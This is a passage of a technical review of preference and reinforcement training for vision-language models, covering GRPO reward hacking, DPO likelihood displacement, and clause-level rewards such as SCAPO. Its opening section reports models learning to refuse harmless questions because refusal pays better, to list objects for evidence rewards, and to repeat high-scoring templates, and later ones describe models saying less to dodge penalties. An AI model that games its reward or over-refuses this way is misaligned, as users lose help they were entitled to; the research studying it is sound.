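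In the main task, the model saw an image and a question and had to answer harmless questions but refuse risky ones. After supervised tuning, each model learned by GRPO from 649 clear-cut questions, or from 906 when the researchers added ambiguous ones. They found three kinds of reward hacking:

- In decision hacking, the model refuses harmless questions because refusing pays better on average.
- In evidence hacking, it mentions objects to collect a reward for visual evidence, without using the image to answer.
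- In reward-form hacking, it gives the same high-scoring template whatever the question.

The simplest reward considered only whether the model refused. Refusing a risky question earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while answering a harmless question earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5. Suppose the model thinks a question is risky with probability $p$. Refusing has the higher expected reward when

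$$3p-1.5(1-p)>-3p+1.5(1-p),$$

which means whenever $p$ is above one third. By the paper's sample counts, 36% of the clear-cut training questions were risky, so a model that refused everything without looking at the image would score slightly better than one that answered everything. A penalty of 0.01 points per word favoured short refusals even more.

A second reward added points for sharing words with a reference answer. A third also added points for naming things in the image and deducted points for words found in neither the reference answer nor a list of the image's contents. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged whether each response was reward hacking. The table shows the percentage of responses it judged to be hacking on 320 clear-cut test questions.

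| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to answer or refuse | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Decision and reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Decision, reference answer and image keywords | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked the reward less, and so did models whose reward took the reference answer into account, but neither change solved the problem. With the simplest reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the 32B model's responses lower than those the same model gave before reinforcement learning. With the reference answer included, the 32B model's average quality rose by 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but 26.4% of its responses still got worse.

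To check whether training was creating failures or leaving old ones in place, the researchers looked only at responses whose reward had risen. Hacking was more common among these than among all responses. This held for both the 2B and 32B models and for both of the first two rewards. These rewards therefore favoured responses the judge rated as bad.

Ambiguous questions increased the rate further. For the 2B model, it rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the simplest reward and from 27.7% to 36.7% with image keywords. The simplest reward again encouraged this, because refusing an ambiguous question earned 2 points and answering it earned only 0.5. The ambiguous questions were in both the training and test sets, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from training on them.

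Adding image keywords to the reward made hacking slightly more common at every model size, by 2 to 3 percentage points, or about 7 to 11 responses. A response can earn the keyword reward by listing objects without using them to answer. In a separate test on questions about charts, Qwen3-VL-235B judged whether the claims in each response matched the image, and adding its verdict to the reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers conclude that visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable, which is plausible, but the two tests differed in the task as well as the check.

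Charts also showed that a reward can rise far more than accuracy does. When the reward checked only the answer's format, it grew to 4.7 times its original value, while accuracy grew to 1.1 times.

The researchers compared algorithms under a reward designed to be exploited. One exact refusal sentence earned 5 points, and most other responses lost at least 1. GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53% across the model sizes tested. RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, had a rate of 67% to 68%. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping, fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B.

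The researchers recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But in the 2B runs, GRPO was also the slowest to raise its reward, so it may just have been slower to learn the rewarded behaviour. Longer training could narrow the gap.

### Why images make rewards easier to exploit

Automatic rewards for text have flaws too, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies some causes particular to images. When a reward checks only the final answer, a model gets the same score whether it read the diagram or guessed from the wording of the question. Guessing is often easier, so training can reinforce answers that ignore the image.

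Simple scoring rules for visual tasks also have gaps. Some models asked to draw a box around an object learned to draw it around the whole image or shrink it to a single pixel, because this raised their score. Developers can close individual gaps, for example by penalising box size. Other methods make the model describe the image before it sees the question, or skip the training update when the model has misread the image.

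RLHF has a similar problem when the reward model can't make out the image well, as happened in the first attempts at LLaVA-RLHF.

### What direct training makes easier

DPO avoids several of these problems because it trains on a fixed set of pairs. The model doesn't generate responses during training, so a bad update can't spoil the next batch of data. There is also no value model to make poor predictions. Researchers can compute the gradient for each pair exactly, whereas PPO estimates it from sampled responses. Training is also quick, taking under an hour for RLHF-V.

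*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that the teams behind the large language models Llama 3 and Qwen2 also found that DPO took less compute and trained more stably than algorithms such as PPO. But the Llama 3 team had to modify the loss to make training steadier, by leaving out special formatting tokens and adding a term that directly rewards the probability of the preferred response.

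DPO's results also depend on its settings. *DA-DPO* (2026) notes that $\beta$ matters enough that other researchers have developed a version of DPO that adjusts it during training. DDPO adds a second setting, the weight $\gamma$ on corrected words. The RLHF-V results use only one value of each, so they don't show how sensitive the method is to them.

Yu and colleagues write that their corrections prevent reward hacking. Their method has no reward model for the policy to exploit, but the DPO loss measures only how well the model separates the training pairs, so the loss can keep falling after the model has stopped getting more accurate.

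### How both responses can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how much the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses has grown since the start of training, so it can fall even if both responses become less likely. Suppose training lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 2 and the rejected one's by 5. With $\beta=0.5$, the margin is $0.5\times(-2+5)=1.5$, and the loss falls from its initial value of $\log 2\approx0.69$ to 0.20. Yet the model is now $e^2\approx7.4$ times less likely to write the preferred response and about 148 times less likely to write the rejected one. The lost probability has gone to responses that aren't in the pair.

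A drop like this can be harmless if it is spread evenly over the response. In a response of 64 tokens, each token becomes only about 3% less likely, and the model may write an equally accurate description in other words. It matters more if most of the drop falls on the corrected word. If "framed picture" and "clock" both become less likely, the model may start describing a mirror instead.

In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this effect likelihood displacement. They showed it in text models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers, which rules out many other explanations. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the model became more likely to answer "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from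 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

Their explanation is geometric. To choose the next token, a language model computes a vector called the hidden state and compares it with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens whose vectors match it better are more likely to be chosen. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If these two vectors are similar, most of their shared part cancels, and the remaining direction can point towards a different token.

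For example, suppose one coordinate of these vectors represents agreement, with "Yes" at 3, "No" at −3 and "Never" at −4, and the three vectors are otherwise identical. "No" minus "Never" is then $-3-(-4)=1$, which points towards agreement. Moving the hidden state one unit in that direction adds 3 to the score for "Yes" and subtracts 3 from "No" and 4 from "Never". The score for "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score for "Yes" rises far more.

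### Are small edits especially at risk?

Corrections to image descriptions often swap one word for a similar one, such as "left" for "right" or "two" for "three". Positions, numbers and attributes made up 47% of the corrections in RLHF-V. The vectors for such words are probably close together, so training on the correction could raise the probability of a third word that is also wrong.

For longer responses, the hidden states at every position matter too. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden states over the preferred response and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one, Razin and colleagues define a similarity score, CHES, as

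$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

The higher the score, the more training tends to lower the probability of the preferred response. In a pair with a very small edit, the two sums are almost equal and the score is close to zero, which is the highest possible score when both sums have the same magnitude. Two independently written responses of similar length usually have a negative score, which means that training tends to make the preferred one more likely. Small edits largely lose this increase. However, a score near zero also means that the hidden states do little to lower the preferred response's probability, so the theory doesn't predict that every small edit will make the preferred response less likely.

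According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues suggested that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The CHES score ranked the groups perfectly by how far the preferred responses fell in probability, but edit distance didn't predict this drop. At nearly every level of edit distance, the preferred responses became more likely on average. However, UltraFeedback's responses come from different models rather than from an annotator's edits, so even its most similar pairs may differ more than a description and a version with two words corrected.

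Another text experiment fits the idea that small edits are at risk of displacement. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained a model on revisions of its own answers, DPO helped far less than APO-zero, which directly makes the preferred response more likely. Displacement could explain part of the gap, though the two losses also differ in other ways. The RLHF-V results are hallucination rates and quality scores, so they don't show whether the corrected responses became more or less likely. Hallucinations fell substantially, so any displacement didn't cancel the benefit.

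Displacement can do harm in other settings. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training often compared two very similar texts. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to add a term that rewards the probability of the preferred response, as the Llama 3 team did:

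$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

In the example above, the DPO loss fell by 0.49 while the log-probability of the preferred response fell by 2. With the extra term, this change lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.25. In the refusal experiment, adding such a term prevented the fall in refusals. But in a vision-language model, the term brings back some of the risk of imitation, because it can train the model to mention details it can't see.

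Another option is to remove the pairs most likely to cause displacement. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate more than the extra term did. With localised corrections, though, filtering could discard the small edits that annotators made, while adding a term to the loss keeps all the data.

Sarkar and Etemad (2025), in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*, keep the small edits and change both parts of the loss. Their method, RRPO, compares only the phrases that differ and penalises drift at every token of the preferred response. If $s_k^w$ and $s_k^l$ are the correct and incorrect versions of the $k$-th phrase, and $r(s)$ is $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios of the tokens in a phrase, the loss for one pair is

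$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_k\big[r(s_k^w)-r(s_k^l)\big]\Big)+\alpha\sum_{i}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{w,<i})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{w,<i})\big].$$

The second term has the opposite sign in the paper's formula, which would reward drift, but the text describes it as a penalty. Without this term, the model could lower the loss by producing the right phrases in short, incomplete answers. The term also limits how far the probability of the preferred response can fall.

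To build the training pairs, Sarkar and Etemad hid parts of each video frame and shuffled the frames, which led the model to rely on learned associations. They kept its wrong answers as the rejected responses. For long answers, GPT-4o-mini inserted the same mistakes into a correct answer so that the two versions matched closely.

The RRPO paper argues that RRPO is more stable because its gradient comes from fewer tokens. If each token contributes at most a fixed amount, counting only the differing phrases lowers the maximum gradient. But a lower maximum doesn't guarantee a smaller gradient in practice. In closely matched pairs, the contributions of shared words already partly cancel under DPO, so the actual difference may be smaller than the argument suggests.

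The measurements are more convincing. RRPO ended with a KL divergence of 1 from the original model, compared with 20 for DPO, even though RRPO used a higher learning rate. The table shows results for LongVU, a 7B video model. VideoHallucer tests for hallucination, and higher scores are better. The last column is the average gain over four benchmarks, one of which is VideoHallucer.

| Training | VideoHallucer | Average gain |
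|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | – |
| DPO | 40.9 | 0.7 |
| DDPO | 41.7 | 0.9 |
| RRPO without the drift penalty | 39.1 | 0.6 |
| RRPO with whole responses instead of phrases | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| RRPO | 44.0 | 2.5 |

Comparing only the phrases that differ did not reduce hallucination by itself. The drift penalty helped even when training compared whole responses, and combining it with phrase-level comparison worked best. DDPO, the method behind RLHF-V, was only slightly better than DPO. These results suggest that localised training needs a strong constraint on the rest of the response.

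RRPO also preserved other abilities better than DPO in LLaVA-Video, another 7B model. DPO raised the model's VideoHallucer score from 50.0 to 53.3 but lowered its scores on two general video tests by about one point each. RRPO raised the VideoHallucer score to 55.7 and both general scores by about half a point. These results are for video models and automatically generated errors, so results may differ for human corrections to image descriptions.

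### Does it help to keep generating new responses?

DPO is easy to run because its dataset is fixed, but the data becomes outdated as the model changes. Online DPO is meant to avoid this without returning to PPO. During training, the model writes new pairs of responses, a judge picks the better response in each pair, and the model learns from the pair with the DPO loss. This requires no value model and often no separate reward model. But the judge takes over the reward model's role, so the trained model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

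*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) compared fixed and newly generated data using the same starting model, LLaVA 1.6, because earlier projects had changed the base model, the data and the algorithm all at once. The larger 34B version of LLaVA 1.6 judged the new responses. The team also tried a mixture in which each training example had an equal chance of coming from the fixed dataset or from the current model. They found that mixing can improve results in some cases, especially when each type of data improves different things.

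Some recent developers also combine the two. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open multimodal model, the 70B version trained first on a fixed dataset and then with online DPO, while the 8B version used only online DPO. The developers report that starting with fixed data improved the larger model's abilities in all areas. The preference data contained no images, so these results are weak evidence about hallucinations in image descriptions.

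Human corrections could be the fixed part of such a mixture, while newly generated responses could reveal errors the annotators never saw. None of these experiments compares localised corrections with PPO using the same starting model, comparable feedback, and several learning rates and seeds. The argument that corrections train more stably rests mainly on how the methods work and on general experience with DPO.

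## Can reinforcement learning use feedback on parts of a response?

Reinforcement learning can give each sentence or clause its own reward, instead of one score for the whole response, and train on those rewards with PPO or GRPO. As in RLHF, the model trains on mistakes it currently makes, but the rewards also show where they are. This has worked in several experiments, but only when the reward also favours accurate detail, because a model penalised only for errors can avoid them by describing less.

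### Separate rewards for sentences and types of error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, ran two experiments on text. In the first, GPT-2 learned to continue prompts without toxic language. An existing classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 1. One version of the model received a single reward for the whole continuation, and another received a reward after each sentence. If $T$ is the toxicity score and $s_1,\dots,s_j$ are the sentences so far, the reward for sentence $j$ was

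$$r_j=T(s_1,\dots,s_{j-1})-T(s_1,\dots,s_j).$$

When these rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total depends only on the toxicity of the finished text, just like the single reward. The two versions therefore measured the same thing but gave the reward at different times.

The team sampled four continuations per prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. This score averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per response, and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence. The sentence-reward model also had a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model, and a weaker penalty tends to lower toxicity by itself. But it also tends to make text less fluent, and the sentence-reward model's text was more fluent than the single-reward model's. The timing of the rewards therefore probably explains much of the difference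 in toxicity.

In the second experiment, the language model T5-large answered questions from Wikipedia passages. Workers marked irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. They often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but two workers agreed on whether a clause was irrelevant or repetitive in 83% of cases, and on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%. The team therefore trained three reward models, which judged relevance by the clause, accuracy by the sentence and completeness by the whole response. The reward for the $i$-th token was

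$$r_i=\sum_k\sum_j \mathbb{1}[i=e_{k,j}]\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

Here $R_k$ is the $k$-th reward model, $w_k$ is its weight and $e_{k,j}$ is the last token of the $j$-th segment that $R_k$ scores. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each reward is given as soon as its segment ends. The rest of training was ordinary PPO, and the extra reward models added only about 1% to the training time.

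People judged the models' answers to 200 questions. The model trained with three reward models made fewer factual errors than one trained by RLHF on whole-response comparisons, and it wrote less irrelevant or repetitive text. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. People preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the RLHF model's in 24.5%, a difference of 12 questions that could easily be due to chance.

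One reason for the improvement may be that specific questions are easier for a reward model to learn. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the model trained on overall preferences agreed with people only 57.2% of the time, not much better than guessing.

The experiment also gives a rare comparison of annotation costs. Workers took about six minutes and earned about $1.65 per question, whether they marked and corrected the errors in one answer or compared four answers with each other, which gave six pairs. One corrected answer therefore cost as much as six comparisons, whereas in the RLHF-V experiment one correction seemed to replace 11. However, checking text against a passage may take less time than checking it against an image, and six pairs drawn from four answers contain less information than six separate pairs.

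The three reward models partly worked against each other. Wu and colleagues removed them one at a time, with these results:

| Reward models | Sentences judged accurate | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance model | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No accuracy model | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness model | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the language model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the completeness model, it wrote concise, factual answers that left out relevant information. The same problem has proved much more serious in image description.

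### How models learn to say less

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics. Giving every token in a response the same advantage is better suited to a problem with one final answer than to a description with many separate claims.

Suppose each object a model mentions has a 10% chance of being absent from the image, independently of the others. A description with three objects is free of such errors 73% of the time, and one with ten objects only 35% of the time. If the reward depends only on whether there is an error, short descriptions will be rewarded more often. GRPO then makes all their tokens more likely, including the one that ends the response, and makes the accurate parts of the longer descriptions less likely.

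Penalising only the wrong words still gives a model an incentive to write less. *ESREAL* (2024) trained vision-language models with penalties on individual tokens for wrong objects, attributes and relations, plus a reward for the description as a whole. When the researchers removed that reward, the models avoided the penalties by writing as little as possible, and their score for similarity to human captions fell by 51%. When the researchers instead kept only the whole-description reward, hallucination got worse, so the models needed both kinds of feedback.

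*FGAIF* (2024) applied the design of Wu and colleagues to images in a form closer to the original. It used AI-written labels to train three reward models that detect wrong objects, attributes and relations in each clause.

### How SCAPO rewards each clause

The method in *Beyond Saying Less*, subsentence-level credit assignment for on-policy optimisation (SCAPO), penalises false clauses and rewards true ones. A subsentence is roughly a clause.

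The rewards come from a set of labels called Dense Object Presence and Absence (DOPA). Most image datasets list only some of the objects in each image, so if a model mentions an object that isn't on the list, the training program can't determine whether the model is wrong or the list is incomplete. DOPA avoids this by recording whether each of 160 kinds of object is present in each of 5,000 photographs.

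The researchers chose 160 objects that the model tended to mention and listed 894 words and phrases for them. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger vision-language model, then judged all 800,000 combinations of image and object. People checked 30 random images for each object. If they found errors, the team rewrote the instructions for that object, ran the judge again and checked 30 new images, repeating this until a sample had no errors.

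During training, the model writes eight descriptions of each photograph. A program divides them into clauses and looks up the objects in each clause. The reward for a clause is

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if it mentions any listed object that is absent,}\\ -0.1 & \text{if it mentions no listed object,}\\ +1 & \text{if it mentions a present object for the first time,}\\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats present objects.}\end{cases}$$

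The program checks these conditions from top to bottom, so a correct object can't make up for a false one in the same clause. The small penalty for clauses without a listed object discourages the model from filling the description with vague remarks.

SCAPO then uses each clause's reward directly as the advantage for every token in that clause. It has no value model and doesn't compare the responses in a group, but it keeps PPO's clip and the KL penalty.

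### The same description under GRPO and SCAPO

Suppose a photograph shows a sofa, a lamp and a framed picture, and the model writes, "There is a grey sofa, a clock hangs above it, and a lamp stands beside it." Only the clause about the clock mentions an object that isn't in the photograph.

Suppose the reward for GRPO is the share of mentioned objects that are in the image. This description scores 2/3. Two others in the group are just "There is a grey sofa" and score 1. A fourth mentions the sofa, a clock and a plant, but only the sofa is there, so it scores 1/3. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so our description has an advantage of −0.30 and the two short ones have +0.90.

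*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO with a reward for each step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps. The table includes this version, but with SCAPO's clause rewards and no normalisation.

| Clause | GRPO, one reward | Sum of own and later rewards | SCAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a grey sofa" | −0.30 | +1 | +1 |
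| "a clock hangs above it" | −0.30 | 0 | −1 |
| "and a lamp stands beside it" | −0.30 | +1 | +1 |

GRPO makes the model less likely to mention the sofa and the lamp as well as the invented clock, and it rewards the descriptions that stopped after the sofa. Adding up later rewards lets the true statement about the lamp cancel the penalty for the clock. Adding them up makes sense in mathematics, where a later step depends on an earlier one, but the model could have described the lamp without inventing the clock. SCAPO penalises only the clause that mentions the clock.

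Even so, SCAPO is less precise than a human correction. It penalises "hangs above it", although something does hang there, and it rewards "a grey sofa" even if the sofa is brown. It also doesn't show the model what to write instead of "clock". The model can learn that only by writing "a framed picture hangs above it" in another sample and being rewarded for it.

### What SCAPO improved

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SCAPO and with several other methods. Their main score is the harmonic mean of coverage and accuracy (the share of mentioned objects that are present), so it is low if either one is low. DPO and OPA-DPO learned from the model's own responses, annotated by Qwen3.6-27B, while the reinforcement learning methods all used the DOPA labels.

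| Training | AMBER | COCO photographs, DOPA vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 70.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 53.9 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 51.4 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 33.3 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 78.7 |

GRPO and its variant DAPO left the model with a lower score than before training because its descriptions contained fewer facts. In a separate test, an AI judge split detailed descriptions into atomic facts, and the average number fell from 41.6 to 31.7 with GRPO and to 24.3 with DAPO, though the remaining facts were more accurate. SCAPO also made the descriptions more accurate but kept about as many facts as before.

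On AMBER, though, SCAPO's gain came almost entirely from coverage, which rose from 64.0% to 73.2%. The mention-level hallucination rate was 4.9% before training and 4.8% after. On the COCO photographs, the hallucination rate fell from 11.8% to 9.4% and coverage rose from 50.5% to 69.6%.

A lower rate can still mean more false objects if the model mentions many more objects overall. For a hallucination rate $h$ and coverage $c$, the number of false objects is proportional to

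$$\frac{c\,h}{1-h}.$$

By this calculation, the trained model mentioned about 12% more false objects per description on AMBER and 7% more on the COCO photographs, though its descriptions also told the reader much more about each image. But on MMHal-Bench, where most questions don't ask for a full description, the share of responses containing hallucinations fell from 39.6% to 33.3%, a difference of six responses.

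The reward itself may encourage some of these errors. If the model assigns probability $p$ to an object being present, mentioning it in a new clause has an expected reward of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. This exceeds the −0.1 reward for a clause with no listed object when $p$ is above 0.45, so mentioning an object can pay off even when it is slightly more likely to be absent than present. If the penalty for a false object were 3 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to about 0.73. The right penalty depends on whether users prefer a fuller description or one with fewer false objects.

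### Dense labels matter as much as local credit

To see how much the DOPA labels contributed, the researchers also trained with SCAPO using only COCO's standard object labels, which covered an average of 2.7 objects per response, compared with 5.1 for DOPA. On AMBER, this version had a hallucination rate of 4.6% and coverage of 66.1%, for a combined score of 78.1. About three-quarters of the gain over the untrained model therefore depended on the denser labels. But those labels weren't enough on their own, since GRPO scored only 69.9 with them.

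The researchers also compared ways of assigning rewards during training:

- With a response-level penalty for hallucination, the hallucination rate fell to 4%, but coverage collapsed.
- With a response-level reward for accuracy and coverage combined, coverage rose, but so did the hallucination rate, to 17%.
- With a separate reward for each object, both rates rose and training was unstable.
- With a reward for each clause, coverage rose steadily and the hallucination rate stayed low.

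Finer credit is therefore not always better. The researchers suggest that rewarding single objects breaks up the meaning of a clause, which is plausible, though they didn't test this explanation separately. The S2T-RLHF experiments on text had a similar result, since token scores caused more drift than sentence scores. A clause may be a good unit because it usually contains one claim and the words needed to express it.

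The first two results also show that GRPO's performance depends heavily on its response-level reward. A reward that better balances accuracy and coverage might narrow the gap with SCAPO. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) takes this approach, judging each claim in a caption separately but combining the verdicts into a single reward for the whole caption.

### What the labels leave out

SCAPO can only learn about the 160 listed objects. It ignores wrong colours, positions and actions, which account for much of what people corrected in RLHF-V. A clause that mentions only an object outside the list gets the same −0.1 as an empty remark, even if the mention is correct.

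The human checks of the labels were also limited. Thirty correct labels in a row are consistent with an error rate of almost 10%, and the final samples covered only 0.6% of all labels. Of the 160 objects, 76 appear in fewer than 2% of the images. If the samples were fully random, most samples for these objects would contain no image showing the object, so they could not be used to check whether the AI judge was right when it marked the object as present.

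SCAPO's improvement on yes/no questions mostly comes from a change to the prompt. Accuracy on AMBER's questions rose from 83.9% to 87.4%, but the trained model first described the image and then answered with that description in its prompt. The untrained model reached 86.9% when it did the same, so training added only 0.5 of the 3.5 points.

The gains were smaller for the newer Qwen3-VL. Its combined score on AMBER rose from 76.0 to 78.8, and its score on the COCO photographs from 67.1 to 73.1. Qwen2.5-VL-7B doesn't seem to have lost general ability, since its scores on five broader benchmarks changed by less than a point or improved slightly.

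### When each part has its own reference answer

Some tasks already divide a response into parts, such as a caption for each panel of a figure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SD-GRPO*, compare each part with the same part of the other responses in the group. If response $k$ earns $r_{k,s}$ for its part $s$, the advantage for every token in that part is

$$A_{k,s}=\frac{r_{k,s}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{1,s},\dots,r_{G,s})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{1,s},\dots,r_{G,s})}.$$

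A good caption for the third panel then gets credit even if the other captions are poor. This requires every response to have a matching third part, which free-form descriptions lack. SCAPO avoids the problem by not comparing clauses between responses.

Kim and colleagues also worked out how much credit ordinary GRPO misplaces. If $\kappa$ is the correlation between the advantage of the whole response and that of one part, the average squared difference between the two is

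$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A_k-A_{k,s})^2\big]=2(1-\kappa).$$

If the whole-response reward is the average over $S$ parts that are independent and equally variable, $\kappa$ is $1/\sqrt{S}$. With four parts, the average squared error is 1, equal to the variance of the correct advantage. With seven parts, it is about 1.24. Longer parts make the problem worse because the wrong advantage then affects more tokens.

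In the first experiment, Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 4 billion parameters described three, five or seven unrelated photographs side by side. The reward measured how similar in meaning each description was to a human-written one. Rewarding each description separately helped both models most with seven photographs. For the 2B model, it raised similarity from 0.370 to 0.383 with three photographs and from 0.332 to 0.357 with seven.

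The second experiment asked four questions about a set of charts. When the models reasoned before each answer, separate rewards raised accuracy by 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points across three model sizes and two versions of GRPO. When they answered directly, the change ranged from −1.7 to +1.9 points. Direct answers are only a few tokens long, so they have less misplaced credit to remove. With only 272 test questions, one point is about three questions, although the figures are averages over three runs.

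In the third experiment, the models wrote captions for the parts of scientific figures, where one caption often depends on another. Averaging the separate and whole-response advantages worked better than using either alone. GPT-4o picked the resulting captions by margins of 8.5 to 17.5 percentage points. Averaging may also help with descriptions of photographs, because a sentence's usefulness depends partly on what the rest of the description covers. None of these experiments measured hallucination directly.

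### Giving more credit to words that depend on the image

The methods above need to know which parts of a response are right. *Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization* (PGPO), the method that Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, keeps a single reward for the final answer but gives some tokens a larger share of it. At each position, it compares the model's predictions with and without the image. A large difference means that the next token depends strongly on what the image shows. PGPO converts this difference into a score $d_i$ from 0 to 1 and calculates a weight:

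$$w_i=\begin{cases}d_i/0.4 & \text{if } d_i<0.4,\\[2pt] 1+2\,\dfrac{d_i-0.4}{0.6} & \text{if } d_i\ge0.4.\end{cases}$$

It then rescales the weights so that they average 1 within the response, and multiplies the advantage by them.

Ye and colleagues tested PGPO on seven reasoning benchmarks, most of them about mathematics or geometry. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 36.0% accuracy before training, 52.7% with DAPO and 54.7% with PGPO. These averages also include a more image-dependent subset of one benchmark. The paper's headline gain of 18.7 points compares PGPO with the model before this training, so most of it comes from reinforcement learning in general. PGPO's weights added about 2 points. For the 3B model, the weights raised accuracy from DAPO's 43.8% to 46.0% and increased training time by about 10%. With the same extra time, DAPO reached only 43.9%.

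Reducing the weight of words that don't depend on the image helped more than increasing the weight of those that do. The threshold also affected accuracy. When it was 0.6 instead of 0.4, the 3B model scored 56.1% on the MathVerse benchmark, below DAPO's 58.8%.

PGPO is less suited to correcting hallucinations, because it selects words by how much they depend on the image, whether or not they are accurate. In the researchers' analysis of image captions, hallucinated words depended less on the image than accurate ones did. Suppose a response includes an invented "clock" with an image-dependence score of 0.1 and an accurate "sofa" with a score of 0.9. Before rescaling, their weights are 0.25 and 2.67. If the model's final answer is wrong, PGPO penalises "sofa" about 11 times as strongly as "clock". If the answer is right, the same weights help by limiting how much training reinforces "clock".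 Ensuring that the penalty falls on the right word requires a judgement about "clock" itself.

### What could human corrections add?

Researchers could use human corrections to train a reward model that scores parts of a response. Each clause an annotator changed would be labelled wrong and each unchanged clause right, and the reward model would learn to predict these labels from the image and the text. Unlike the DOPA labels, these would cover colours, numbers, positions and actions. The reward model could then score new responses during training without people having to correct them.

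Enough data may already exist to try this. Wu and colleagues trained their reward models on feedback for about 2,850 answers, while the expanded RLHF-V dataset has 5,700 corrected responses and M-HalDetect has 16,000 labelled descriptions. Wu and colleagues also used workers' corrections to train the completeness model, by checking which sampled answers drew on the same parts of the passages as the corrected answer. This is a useful precedent because corrections to image descriptions mostly don't add what the model left out.

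Reward models could also learn from disagreement between annotators. SHROOM-Visions, a public competition to detect hallucinated parts of text about images, provides labels with agreement scores. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) sorts these labels into three levels of agreement: about one-third, two-thirds and full. A reward model trained on them could penalise a phrase less when only some people would object to it.

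Such a reward model would have to be fast. SCAPO's training run scored about 320,000 responses. According to *SpanCalib-VLM* (2026), detectors that write out their findings take up to 23 seconds per response. At that speed, scoring the responses one at a time would take about 85 days. Detectors that label every token in a single pass are much faster and have better-calibrated confidence, but they tend to mark too little of each error.

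The reward model would also have to be accurate. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the accuracy model classified only 77.8% of sentences correctly, even though it was given the passages that contained the answers. A reward model trained on corrections would also learn from the annotators' oversights and unnecessary changes.

A team without localised labels can still spread a whole-response score over the tokens. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a small change in each token's probability would affect the reward model's score, and gives more weight to the changes that should raise it most. The method outperformed GRPO in all four of the paper's text experiments. With images, however, it would still credit the wrong words if the reward model couldn't detect, for example, whether there is a clock on the wall.

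Corrections could also supply correct answers that the model never samples, such as "framed picture" instead of "clock". Training on the corrections first would make those answers more likely, and reinforcement learning could then reward the model when it samples them. None of the vision-language experiments described here tried this combination or trained its rewards on human corrections.

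## How trustworthy do the outputs become?

Training on feedback about errors lowers hallucination rates, but this only means that the model makes fewer of the mistakes a particular test can detect. People who depend on a vision-language model also need it to mention what matters, show when it is unsure and refuse dangerous requests. There is fairly good evidence that models trained this way make fewer false statements, but far fewer studies have looked at the other qualities, and their results are mixed.

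### What the benchmarks can and cannot detect

The table compares the four main benchmarks in more detail.

| Benchmark | Test material | How it finds errors | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
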